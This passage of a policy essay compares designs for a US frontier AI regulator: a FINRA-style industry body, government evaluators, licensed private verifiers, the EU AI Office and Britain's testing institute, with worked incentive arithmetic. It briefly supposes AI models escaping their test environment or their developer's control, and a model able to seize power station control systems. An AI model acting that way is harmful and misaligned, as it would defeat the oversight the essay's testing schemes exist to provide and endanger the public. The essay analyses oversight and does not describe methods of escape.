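Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The statute would set a minimum and maximum rate. If companies spent $500 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $500 million, enough for 300 specialists at his benchmark of $1 million each plus $200 million for testing. The budget would grow with the industry, and no developer could threaten to withhold its fees. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell much of that computing power and also develop models, so the levy would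 reduce their financial influence less than it first appears.

Thomas would separate the staff who design tests from those who check compliance. Examiners would also look at models that developers use only internally, which a check before public release would miss. The body would impose light penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. This division of penalties fits the Alpine ruling well.

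### A rule the supervisor can write

A self-regulatory body has little reason to write more rules than the law requires. Thomas therefore wants the supervisor to be able to request a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the body's response is inadequate. His proposal combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard, and the SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules.

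The electricity industry shows why a backstop is needed. After a cold spell in February 2011 caused blackouts in Texas, the industry's body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, issued a voluntary guideline on preparing power stations for winter. A much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021, and more than 200 people died. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the 2011 blackouts.

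Suppose complying with the industry's own version of a rule would cost developers C, and complying with the supervisor's version would cost them S. If the supervisor would follow through on its threat with probability q, developers gain by writing the rule themselves when

C < qS

If the firms' own rule would cost them $60 million and the supervisor's would cost them $100 million, they will write one only if they think the supervisor is more than 60 per cent likely to act. A supervisor without the staff to write a technical rule can't convincingly threaten to impose one. Thomas's design therefore still requires expertise in government, although less than direct regulation would.

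He would prefer supervision by an expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, but it would need more stability first. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic.

### Would it write rules faster?

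Thomas argues for a private body largely on grounds of speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) does too, saying that frontier AI moves on "a different clock" from federal rulemaking. But neither article reports how long self-regulatory bodies take to write rules, and FINRA's experience suggests that their speed advantage may be small.

FINRA asked for comments on its workplace rules in April 2025. Its board approved a permanent rule on remote inspections of brokers' offices 14 months later, in June 2026, according to FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026). FINRA still had to file the rule with the SEC, which can take up to 240 days after publication to decide on a contested proposal. The four SEC rules in GAO's sample took about 16 months on average from start to finish, so the private body's own procedure took nearly as long as the government agency's whole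 process. However, one FINRA rule may not be typical, and a pilot programme was already in place.

A private AI body could still update its tests quickly. Some minor FINRA rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. Congress could treat new tests the same way, while requiring prior approval for changes to what developers must do. The distinction would be difficult to maintain, because a harder test, like a stricter rule, can keep a model off the market.

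Thomas accepts that Congress could give a government agency the same advantages, but argues that it never has. Congress has, however, given most of them to different agencies separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security is exempt from notice and comment, the national bank regulator is funded by fees from banks, and financial regulators can pay more than the ordinary federal scale. No civil service scale pays close to $1 million, so Thomas's argument is much stronger on pay than on procedure.

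### Would it escape presidential control?

Thomas argues that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will, so a private board offers better protection from politics. A president couldn't dismiss its members, and a new administration wouldn't automatically bring in a new majority, as it does at the FCC.

But the president would control the supervisor. The supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget, and could veto its board candidates and punish it for failing to enforce. A president who wanted weaker safety rules could have the supervisor reject strict ones, and one who disliked a company could use the supervisor's own enforcement powers against it. Thomas would require reasons, public comment and court review for many of the supervisor's actions on rules, which would make interference slower and more visible but not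 prevent it.

Constitutional law makes the problem harder to solve. Courts accept private regulators largely because a government agency has the final say, so removing the agency's control would put the arrangement at risk. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, that FINRA already violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause because people who were not properly appointed are enforcing federal law.

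An AI body created by Congress might be more exposed to this objection than FINRA is. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated members of the board that oversees company auditors as government officers, although Congress had set up that board as a private non-profit. The SEC appointed the board's members, while FINRA's members and board choose its governors. Thomas suggests that the statute could name the AI body's first independent governors, which would make the body look more like a government creation.

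### Funding, access and legitimacy

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* accepts that a body like FINRA could be reasonable but lists problems the idea's supporters haven't solved. The paper is by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who include former AI advisers at the National Security Agency and the US standards institute.

They worry that a body funded by AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies. A public majority might not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of their own. They want "neutral, non-industry money" to pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the industry pays for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because writing standards costs far less than running large tests, so public money could cover the part where bias would do the most harm.

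Independent funding would achieve little without access to the models. Developers now grant that access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. A compulsory body would need a legal right to access models, including those a company hasn't announced.

An AI tester would hold secrets of a kind FINRA has never had to protect. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. Publishing such findings could help attackers, but if the government classified them, the public couldn't judge whether the tests were any good.

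Foreign governments might also reject standards from a body that American companies paid for. And people who worry about jobs or privacy might not trust a body that tested only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear. The second objection seems weaker, since other regulators could handle those issues, and asking one new body to cover every effect of AI would probably make it slower.

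### The White House plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the body would report to the SEC. Claims Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, noted that it was unclear how the plan would be funded and what kinds of tests it would require.

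Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, OpenAI's chief executive called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the order had stalled by late summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-August they described the plan to President Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in the week of 17 August. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting, reports that Zuckerberg objected to the plan but did not ask Trump to drop it. He argued that anyone appointed to the body should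 share Trump's preference for light regulation.

According to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, Zuckerberg had written that month that delaying releases by even a month would endanger America's lead over China. That argument would rule out Hassabis's 30-day review if testing delayed the release of a finished model. By then Sacks was promoting a voluntary rating system like Hollywood's film ratings. He compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for approval.

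By early September, the White House was choosing between a body like FINRA and voluntary ratings, either of which industry would have run (Constantin 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). *Gang of 3* (Duprey 2026) reports that the proposed oversight body "quietly disappeared" after Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia separately called the White House. On 29 September Trump announced the voluntary accord that the SI Force now carries out. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it during a state dinner the week before.

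Semafor reported that industry leaders had done something similar in May, when Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to put an earlier order on hold, although OpenAI supported the order.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the order of events doesn't prove that the calls killed the plan. Officials disagreed among themselves, and the plan could return. But even if the calls only delayed it, they show a weakness in Thomas's argument that a private body would protect AI regulation from politics. Companies can lobby the president over what powers the body has and who joins its first board. They can also lobby against creating the body at all, and if they succeed, they don't need to capture it.

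### Competing private verifiers

Governments could license several competing private regulators instead of relying on one industry body. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, develops this idea. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm. Every AI company would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, which would choose how to achieve those results. The government would check the regulators and could revoke their licences.

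A private regulator could change its methods without going through notice and comment, and one that found a cheaper or more accurate test would win customers. But one that was easier to satisfy would win customers too. Suppose that leniency would bring a private regulator extra profit of g, that its licence is worth V, and that the government would catch it with probability p. Leniency then doesn't pay if

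pV > g

If a regulator can make an extra $5 million by being lenient, but would lose a licence worth $50 million if caught, the government must catch more than one lenient regulator in ten to deter this. For common harms, it can check how often they occur. But a rare disaster may not happen for years, so officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves, and the government would again need its own experts.

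Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025). A developer that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the body ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Each developer would therefore have a reason to want the body to be strict with the others. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, also proposed licensed private bodies whose certificates would help developers defend themselves in some lawsuits.

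Legal protection gives developers a reason to join without a new mandate, but it also weakens lawsuits as a safeguard. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that a lenient verifier never requested. If the verifier is lenient, the public loses the checks provided by both the verifier and the courts.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Credit ratings are the usual cautionary example for private verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

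The housing crash could explain many of the downgrades even if the agencies had been honest. A change in the 1970s gives cleaner evidence of how payment affects ratings. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change but not afterwards. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain, such as those likely to bring high fees.

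More competition didn't solve the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. This is a serious warning for regulatory markets, though in Hadfield and Clark's version a government licensing authority would check results.

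The comparison fits the White House accord much better than a FINRA-style body, because under the accord each company hires its own auditor. Developers couldn't switch from a FINRA-style body to a competitor, and they would have to pay its levy whatever it decided.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy at randomly chosen factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

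Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so repeating an AI test might not settle who was right. Still, the experiment shows that industry money needn't corrupt an audit if the company can't choose the auditor or set the fee. Illinois and California have passed laws on independent AI auditors, and how auditors are chosen and paid under those laws may matter more than how many audits the laws require.

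### Boeing's delegated checks

Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all such work itself. Delegation therefore saves a lot of money and probably time.

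Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. MCAS contributed to both crashes that led regulators to ground the aircraft. The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing hadn't passed on concerns they knew about. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

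The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. The larger problem was that the FAA understood too little about MCAS to notice what Boeing had left out. AI regulators face a similar risk, and they lack aviation's long experience of what makes a design safe.

A FINRA-style body would employ its own testers, so it wouldn't repeat Boeing's arrangement exactly. But Thomas also wants developers to appoint "safety officers", who might need a licence from the body to sign off on evaluations. The developers would employ these officers, much as Boeing employed the FAA's representatives. Thomas would give them a direct line to the body's board and a licence they could take to another employer, which should make it easier to report a problem. But there are only a handful of leading developers, so an officer who angered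 one might still struggle to find another job.

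## How should a government AI regulator be built?

A government agency with its own testers wouldn't have to rely on developers' employees the way the FAA relied on Boeing's. But it would answer to the president, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court took away the main tool Congress had used to keep regulators independent of the White House.

### What the Supreme Court changed

For 90 years, Congress could give the heads of some agencies removal protection, which meant the president could dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. This power rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The court reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so Congress could limit the president's power to fire its commissioners.

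President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause, and she sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court sided with Trump by six votes to three and overruled its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president (Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). He wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)).

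Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, Common Dreams reported. Kagan's main objection, which she raised when the court heard the case in December 2025, was that Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases on the understanding that the president wouldn't control them. If the court removes the protection but leaves the powers, the president gains authority Congress never meant to give. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) also notes that Congress created many agencies after 1935 assuming they would have some independence. Congress can't assume that about an AI regulator, so if it gives an agency the power to block a model, it also gives the president control of that power.

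The court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denied. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, Roberts wrote for the majority that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow. The court decided the case on procedure, so the ruling gives little guidance on which causes would justify a dismissal.

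In *Slaughter*, Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates may not carry executive power, and gave the Federal Reserve as an example. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, an interim order in 2025 had called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that followed the tradition of the first two national banks. Kagan objected at the time that its independence rested on the same legal foundations as that of the other agencies. She had a point, since the Federal Reserve also supervises banks, much as other regulators oversee their industries. But an AI regulator could hardly claim the exception, because it would have no comparable history and blocking a company's product is plainly executive work.

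The decision also weakens the case for having a commission run an AI regulator. The FTC has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. That balance means little if the president can dismiss the members from the other party. Commissions can also be slow, as the FCC was when it lacked a majority for more than two and a half years. A single head would act faster and, after *Slaughter*, be only slightly less independent.

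### What can still protect a regulator

Congress can protect an agency's funding by keeping it out of annual appropriations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in early 2025 the bureau's acting head, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter. Congress then nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. Secure funding doesn't help much if the agency's head doesn't want to spend it, so a statute for an AI regulator could set a minimum that the agency has to spend on testing.

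*Slaughter* concerned the heads of agencies. Career staff still have civil-service protections, although the Trump administration has moved to make it easier to dismiss people in many policy posts. Congress could put testers in a separate career unit that reports what a model can do, and leave the release decision to the agency head. If the law also required the unit to publish its findings within a fixed time, a head who wanted to help a favoured company would have to overrule the testers in public.

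Courts protect an agency's rules better than they protect its head, whom a president can replace in a day. Replacing the rules requires a good explanation. In 1981, soon after Ronald Reagan took office, the federal road safety agency repealed a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court struck down the repeal in 1983 because the agency hadn't given adequate reasons for it.

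Courts scrutinise an agency's failure to act much less than its actions. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have generally refused to review a decision not to enforce the law, so an official who quietly lets a dangerous model through would probably never have to justify it to a judge. Congress could change what happens when the agency does nothing, for example by keeping a model that fails a required test off the market unless the agency head signs a waiver and publishes the reasons. Doing a company a favour would then require a formal decision, which a court could examine.

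State governments offer a further safeguard because the president can't dismiss a state attorney general. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would have let state attorneys general receive incident reports and enforce the law themselves, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A federal law that overrides state rules removes this safeguard, so the argument over state laws matters more after *Slaughter*.

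### Who would set the standards?

The three main bills before Congress would each put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft. The four differ most on whether the government would decide how safe a model has to be.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards that models must meet. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs explained the idea by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

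A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies made a similar request to Senate leaders in September. In their letter (ARI, 2026), the groups called government-set standards and mandatory independent audits the minimum they would expect and argued that voluntary agreements reach only as far as companies allow.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, an official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, in which companies describe the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. A company can revise its framework in days, much faster than an agency can revise a rule. But it can also loosen the framework just before releasing a model that would have breached the old one. Minimum requirements would limit this only if they covered the test results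 that should stop a release, as well as the topics a framework must mention.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models, require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a fixed threshold. If capability on some measure doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, but a limit could hold it to one doubling a year, whatever the starting level.

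Choosing the measure is difficult. If companies specify the limits, as the wording suggests, each has a reason to pick a generous limit and a test on which its models improve slowly. CAISI would need enough expertise to reject a bad proposal.

### Rules that have to come first

The July FRONTIER Act shows how much an agency may have to write before it can regulate anybody. The bill created an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who had to set minimum requirements for company frameworks and for outside assessments of them. The under secretary also had to set application procedures for assessors and rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill set up this post in a single line of its definitions.

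An assessor couldn't apply for a licence until the rules on applications existed. If the under secretary took as long to write them as the SEC did in GAO's sample, the wait before the first application would be about 16 months, plus the time to hire staff and judge the applicants. Congress could shorten the wait by writing a simple first version of the rules into the statute, to apply until the agency replaced it. It could also authorise interim final rules for the first year, with a deadline for the agency to take comments and issue permanent ones.

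The July bill let the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary. Most officials at that level need Senate confirmation, which can take months, so skipping that step would help the agency open quickly. But it would spare the nominee public questions about ties to AI companies. Congress could allow a temporary appointment for six months and require confirmation after that.

The bill has changed since then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) named Republican Jay Obernolte as the member introducing it, but he isn't formally on the revised version. Trahan released a summary of the revision on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

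### Who would test the models, and who would pay?

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, for example by escaping its test environment or helping an employee attack another company. Evaluators who see a model during development can also investigate a concern without waiting for the company to hand over a finished product.

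Evaluators who spend every day at a company may come to think as its staff do. This cultural capture is a bigger risk for them than for agency staff who visit for a few weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce the risk, but each one would need time to learn a new company's systems. Bank supervisors' experience also suggests having a second team, based in the agency, repeat some of the tests.

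Putting evaluators inside companies also requires many people with scarce skills. Twenty evaluators at each of six developers would cost $120 million a year at the $1 million each that Thomas used as a benchmark for a private body. At $170,000 each, the total would be about $20 million, but many of the best candidates would turn the job down. The SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement describes penalties and emergency powers but doesn't mention pay or funding. Without special pay rules and a steady source of money such as a levy, the evaluators could go from being the bill's strongest feature to its weakest, because inexperienced ones would have to ask the developers' staff to explain what they saw.

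The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). He had earlier called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Outside organisations can pay market salaries and may be able to start sooner, but their independence depends on who chooses them. The July FRONTIER Act required rules on disclosing the organisations' funding, but disclosure doesn't stop a company from picking the most lenient verifier.

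Anthropic's draft is weaker on this point. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a bonus for a good report, but evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient to win the next contract. Suppose an evaluator makes $5 million a year from a developer and has a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a mild report but 50 per cent after a harsh one. The harsh report costs it an expected $2 million, even though the fee for each report is the same.

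Evaluators wouldn't need a licence either (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), so they would have none to lose. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund, as the Gujarat experiment did, would fix most of these problems in all three drafts.

### Who could stop a release?

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a company could release one unless the government stepped in to block it. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months.

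Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc reports that the government would also have to prove the risk to a court.

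Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He is probably right if the June export letter was lawful, since it took effect within hours and no judge had to approve it. But Anthropic received that letter and has good reason to want a published standard and a judge. The draft's protection against political misuse is worth having, but involving the judge before the government can act is a problem. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, including wording on state laws that it conceded was "not precise enough".

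US workplace safety law lets some regulators act immediately but requires others to go to court first. When an OSHA inspector finds workers in imminent danger and the employer won't act, the government has to ask a federal court to intervene. A federal mine inspector can order miners out of the dangerous area immediately, and the mine's owner can challenge the order afterwards. Congress presumably gave mine inspectors more power because a mine roof can collapse before a court has time to act. The mine rule is a closer fit for an AI model that anyone can copy or misuse within hours of its release.

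Penalties can't replace the power to stop a release. The July FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that expected to earn $20 million a day from a new model would rather pay the fine for one violation than wait.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator for general-purpose AI models, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, and they also had other work, such as promoting the use of AI. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

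The EU doesn't require approval before a model's release, but its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, a much stronger deterrent than the one in the July FRONTIER Act.

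The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that number without a new law.

A voluntary code of practice sets out what developers should do. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with close to a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The work ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and finished two months after its legal deadline, but nine or ten months is still fast compared with the SEC's average. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

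Industry had a large part in writing the code. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that this gave them privileged access. Campaigners also objected when the third draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. It's hard to tell whether companies caused such changes, because the experts also had to produce something that companies would sign. This gave companies leverage even if they hadn't captured the experts. Most leading Western developers signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the law, but it must show that it complies in another way.

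The EU has been much slower with its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. These were due to apply from August 2026. The private bodies writing the technical standards fell behind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules until as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the missing standards were a real problem. The rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule largely because they depended on a code that the Commission could organise itself. A US law that makes its duties depend on standards from an outside body should specify what applies if the standards are late.

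The EU's AI Office is no more independent of politicians than a bureau in the Commerce Department would be. It is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI companies.

### Testing without regulating

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models but has no power to regulate them. The government set it up in 2023 inside the science and technology department, and it was testing advanced models within months. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, well above ordinary civil-service pay. The institute is good evidence that a government can build testing expertise quickly if it pays for it and treats the job as urgent.

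The institute's lack of power may help it get access, because a company that shows it a weakness gets advice rather than the ban it would risk by showing a regulator. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the company has less at stake in the institute's report and so less reason to buy its silence. But the company also decides whether the institute can test a model, for how long, and whether to act on the results.

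The United States could combine Britain's approach to hiring with a legal right of access. The testers wouldn't have to be the people who decide on penalties, so they could stay on fairly cooperative terms with a company's engineers. A company would still hide more from them than from the British institute, because a bad report could stop a release. A duty to disclose known dangers, with heavy penalties for hiding them, would partly make up for that.

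| Design | What a model has to satisfy | Who tests it | What can stop a release | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | Government order | Rules for licensing the verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval | Waiting for approval |
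| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Order from the commerce secretary | 18 months before most of the bill applies |
| Anthropic's draft | No imminent risk above its damage or casualty limits | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Government proof of the risk to a court | The assessment, then the court |
| EU AI Office | Legal duties, with a voluntary code | Developers, and the office if it chooses | Commission order to restrict or withdraw the model | Requests for documents and talks with the developer |
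| UK institute | Nothing | Government testers, by agreement | The developer's own decision | The developer's willingness to share |

### Is one central regulator a good idea?

One argument for a new expert agency is that existing agencies leave gaps. The FDA can regulate an AI system that diagnoses cancer, and the FAA can regulate one that flies a plane, but a general-purpose model has no single use. No existing agency has the job of checking, before millions of people can use such a model, whether it can design a pathogen. Few experts can do this, and spreading them over a dozen agencies could leave each with too few. With a single agency, a company would also have one body to notify in an emergency.

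Opponents answer that a central regulator gives companies and presidents a single target. Since *Slaughter*, a president can take control of the whole system by replacing one official. Stigler's theory predicts that large developers would also use a licensing system against smaller rivals, who are less able to afford months of testing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies could make society more fragile, because so much would depend on them. They prefer to strengthen defences where harm would occur, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

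Both arguments are strong, but they mostly concern different tasks. Existing agencies are better placed to regulate how hospitals, banks and employers use AI because they already know those fields. Better defences help against a dangerous model from any source, including one a foreign company gives away. Neither replaces testing the few most capable models for dangers that would affect every sector. A central regulator limited to that testing would need fewer staff and have less power to misuse. A testing threshold high enough to exempt small companies would also reduce the risk Stigler described.

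The choice of the Commerce Department is harder to defend because the department's main purpose is to promote American business. When it renamed its AI testing office CAISI in 2025, it also gave the office the task of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of aims. Because of such a conflict, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation.

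A separate agency would take longer to open than an office inside an existing department. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after the Dodd-Frank Act was signed, even though it could take over staff and duties from existing regulators. For AI, the best compromise is probably to start the regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already has testers, and to set a date in the law for it to become a separate agency.

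### Three weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 21 days. Its testers discover that the model can take over the control systems of power stations, which no earlier model could do. They have added safeguards but don't know whether these will hold. Testing the safeguards properly will take between 10 and 40 days, with every length equally likely.

The tests then have a 37 per cent chance of finishing before the release date:

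(21 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10) = 0.37

In the other 63 per cent of cases, the date passes before there is an answer. The outcome then depends mostly on who has to act.

If Britain's institute were the only outside tester, the developer could share the model and take the institute's advice, or release the model on time. The developer could also stall by sending the model in the third week, or by sending a version without the newest abilities.

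The EU's AI Office might already have a report on the model, because developers who signed the code agree to submit one before a release. It could ask for more documents and begin its own tests, but it would be unlikely to finish both and impose a restriction within 21 days. A developer could use up much of that time with slow or incomplete answers, though it would risk a fine. The power to withdraw or recall a model would therefore matter more than any power to prevent its release. Recall works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one whose weights the public has already downloaded.

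Anthropic's draft would probably fail in this case. Evaluators would assess companies periodically, so no assessment might be due in those three weeks. If one began on the first day and took 18 days, the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, and the report could arrive on the day of release. The 72 hours start only when the assessment ends, so a developer could delay the report by being slow to provide access. The government would then have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent and the likely damage above $1 billion, when it might be too early for anyone to know.

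Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have had to report catastrophic risks from its models, including models it used only internally, so the government would at least have learned of the problem. But with no federal standard, officials would have had to decide quickly how much danger was too much, and the developer could have replied that it had followed its own framework. It might also have chosen a verification organisation that was likely to agree with it.

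The SAFE AI Act would work well once fully in force. Evaluators inside the company could learn of the discovery within a day or two, and the commerce secretary could order a halt. During the first 18 months, the secretary would have the emergency power but not most of the measures meant to inform its use, and might hear about the danger only if the developer or an employee reported it. In either period, the developer could appeal to the president, who can dismiss the secretary.

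The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it. The developer would lose about six days on average across all the possible test lengths, or about 29 if a staff shortage made every test take twice as long. Developers would therefore have a reason to support a larger testing budget, as drug companies did when they agreed to pay the FDA. They would also have a reason to demand deadlines, and an approval rushed through in the last week could repeat the FDA's problems. Where the government has to act to stop a release, the same shortage doesn't delay the developer, so the developer has no reason to want a better-staffed regulator.

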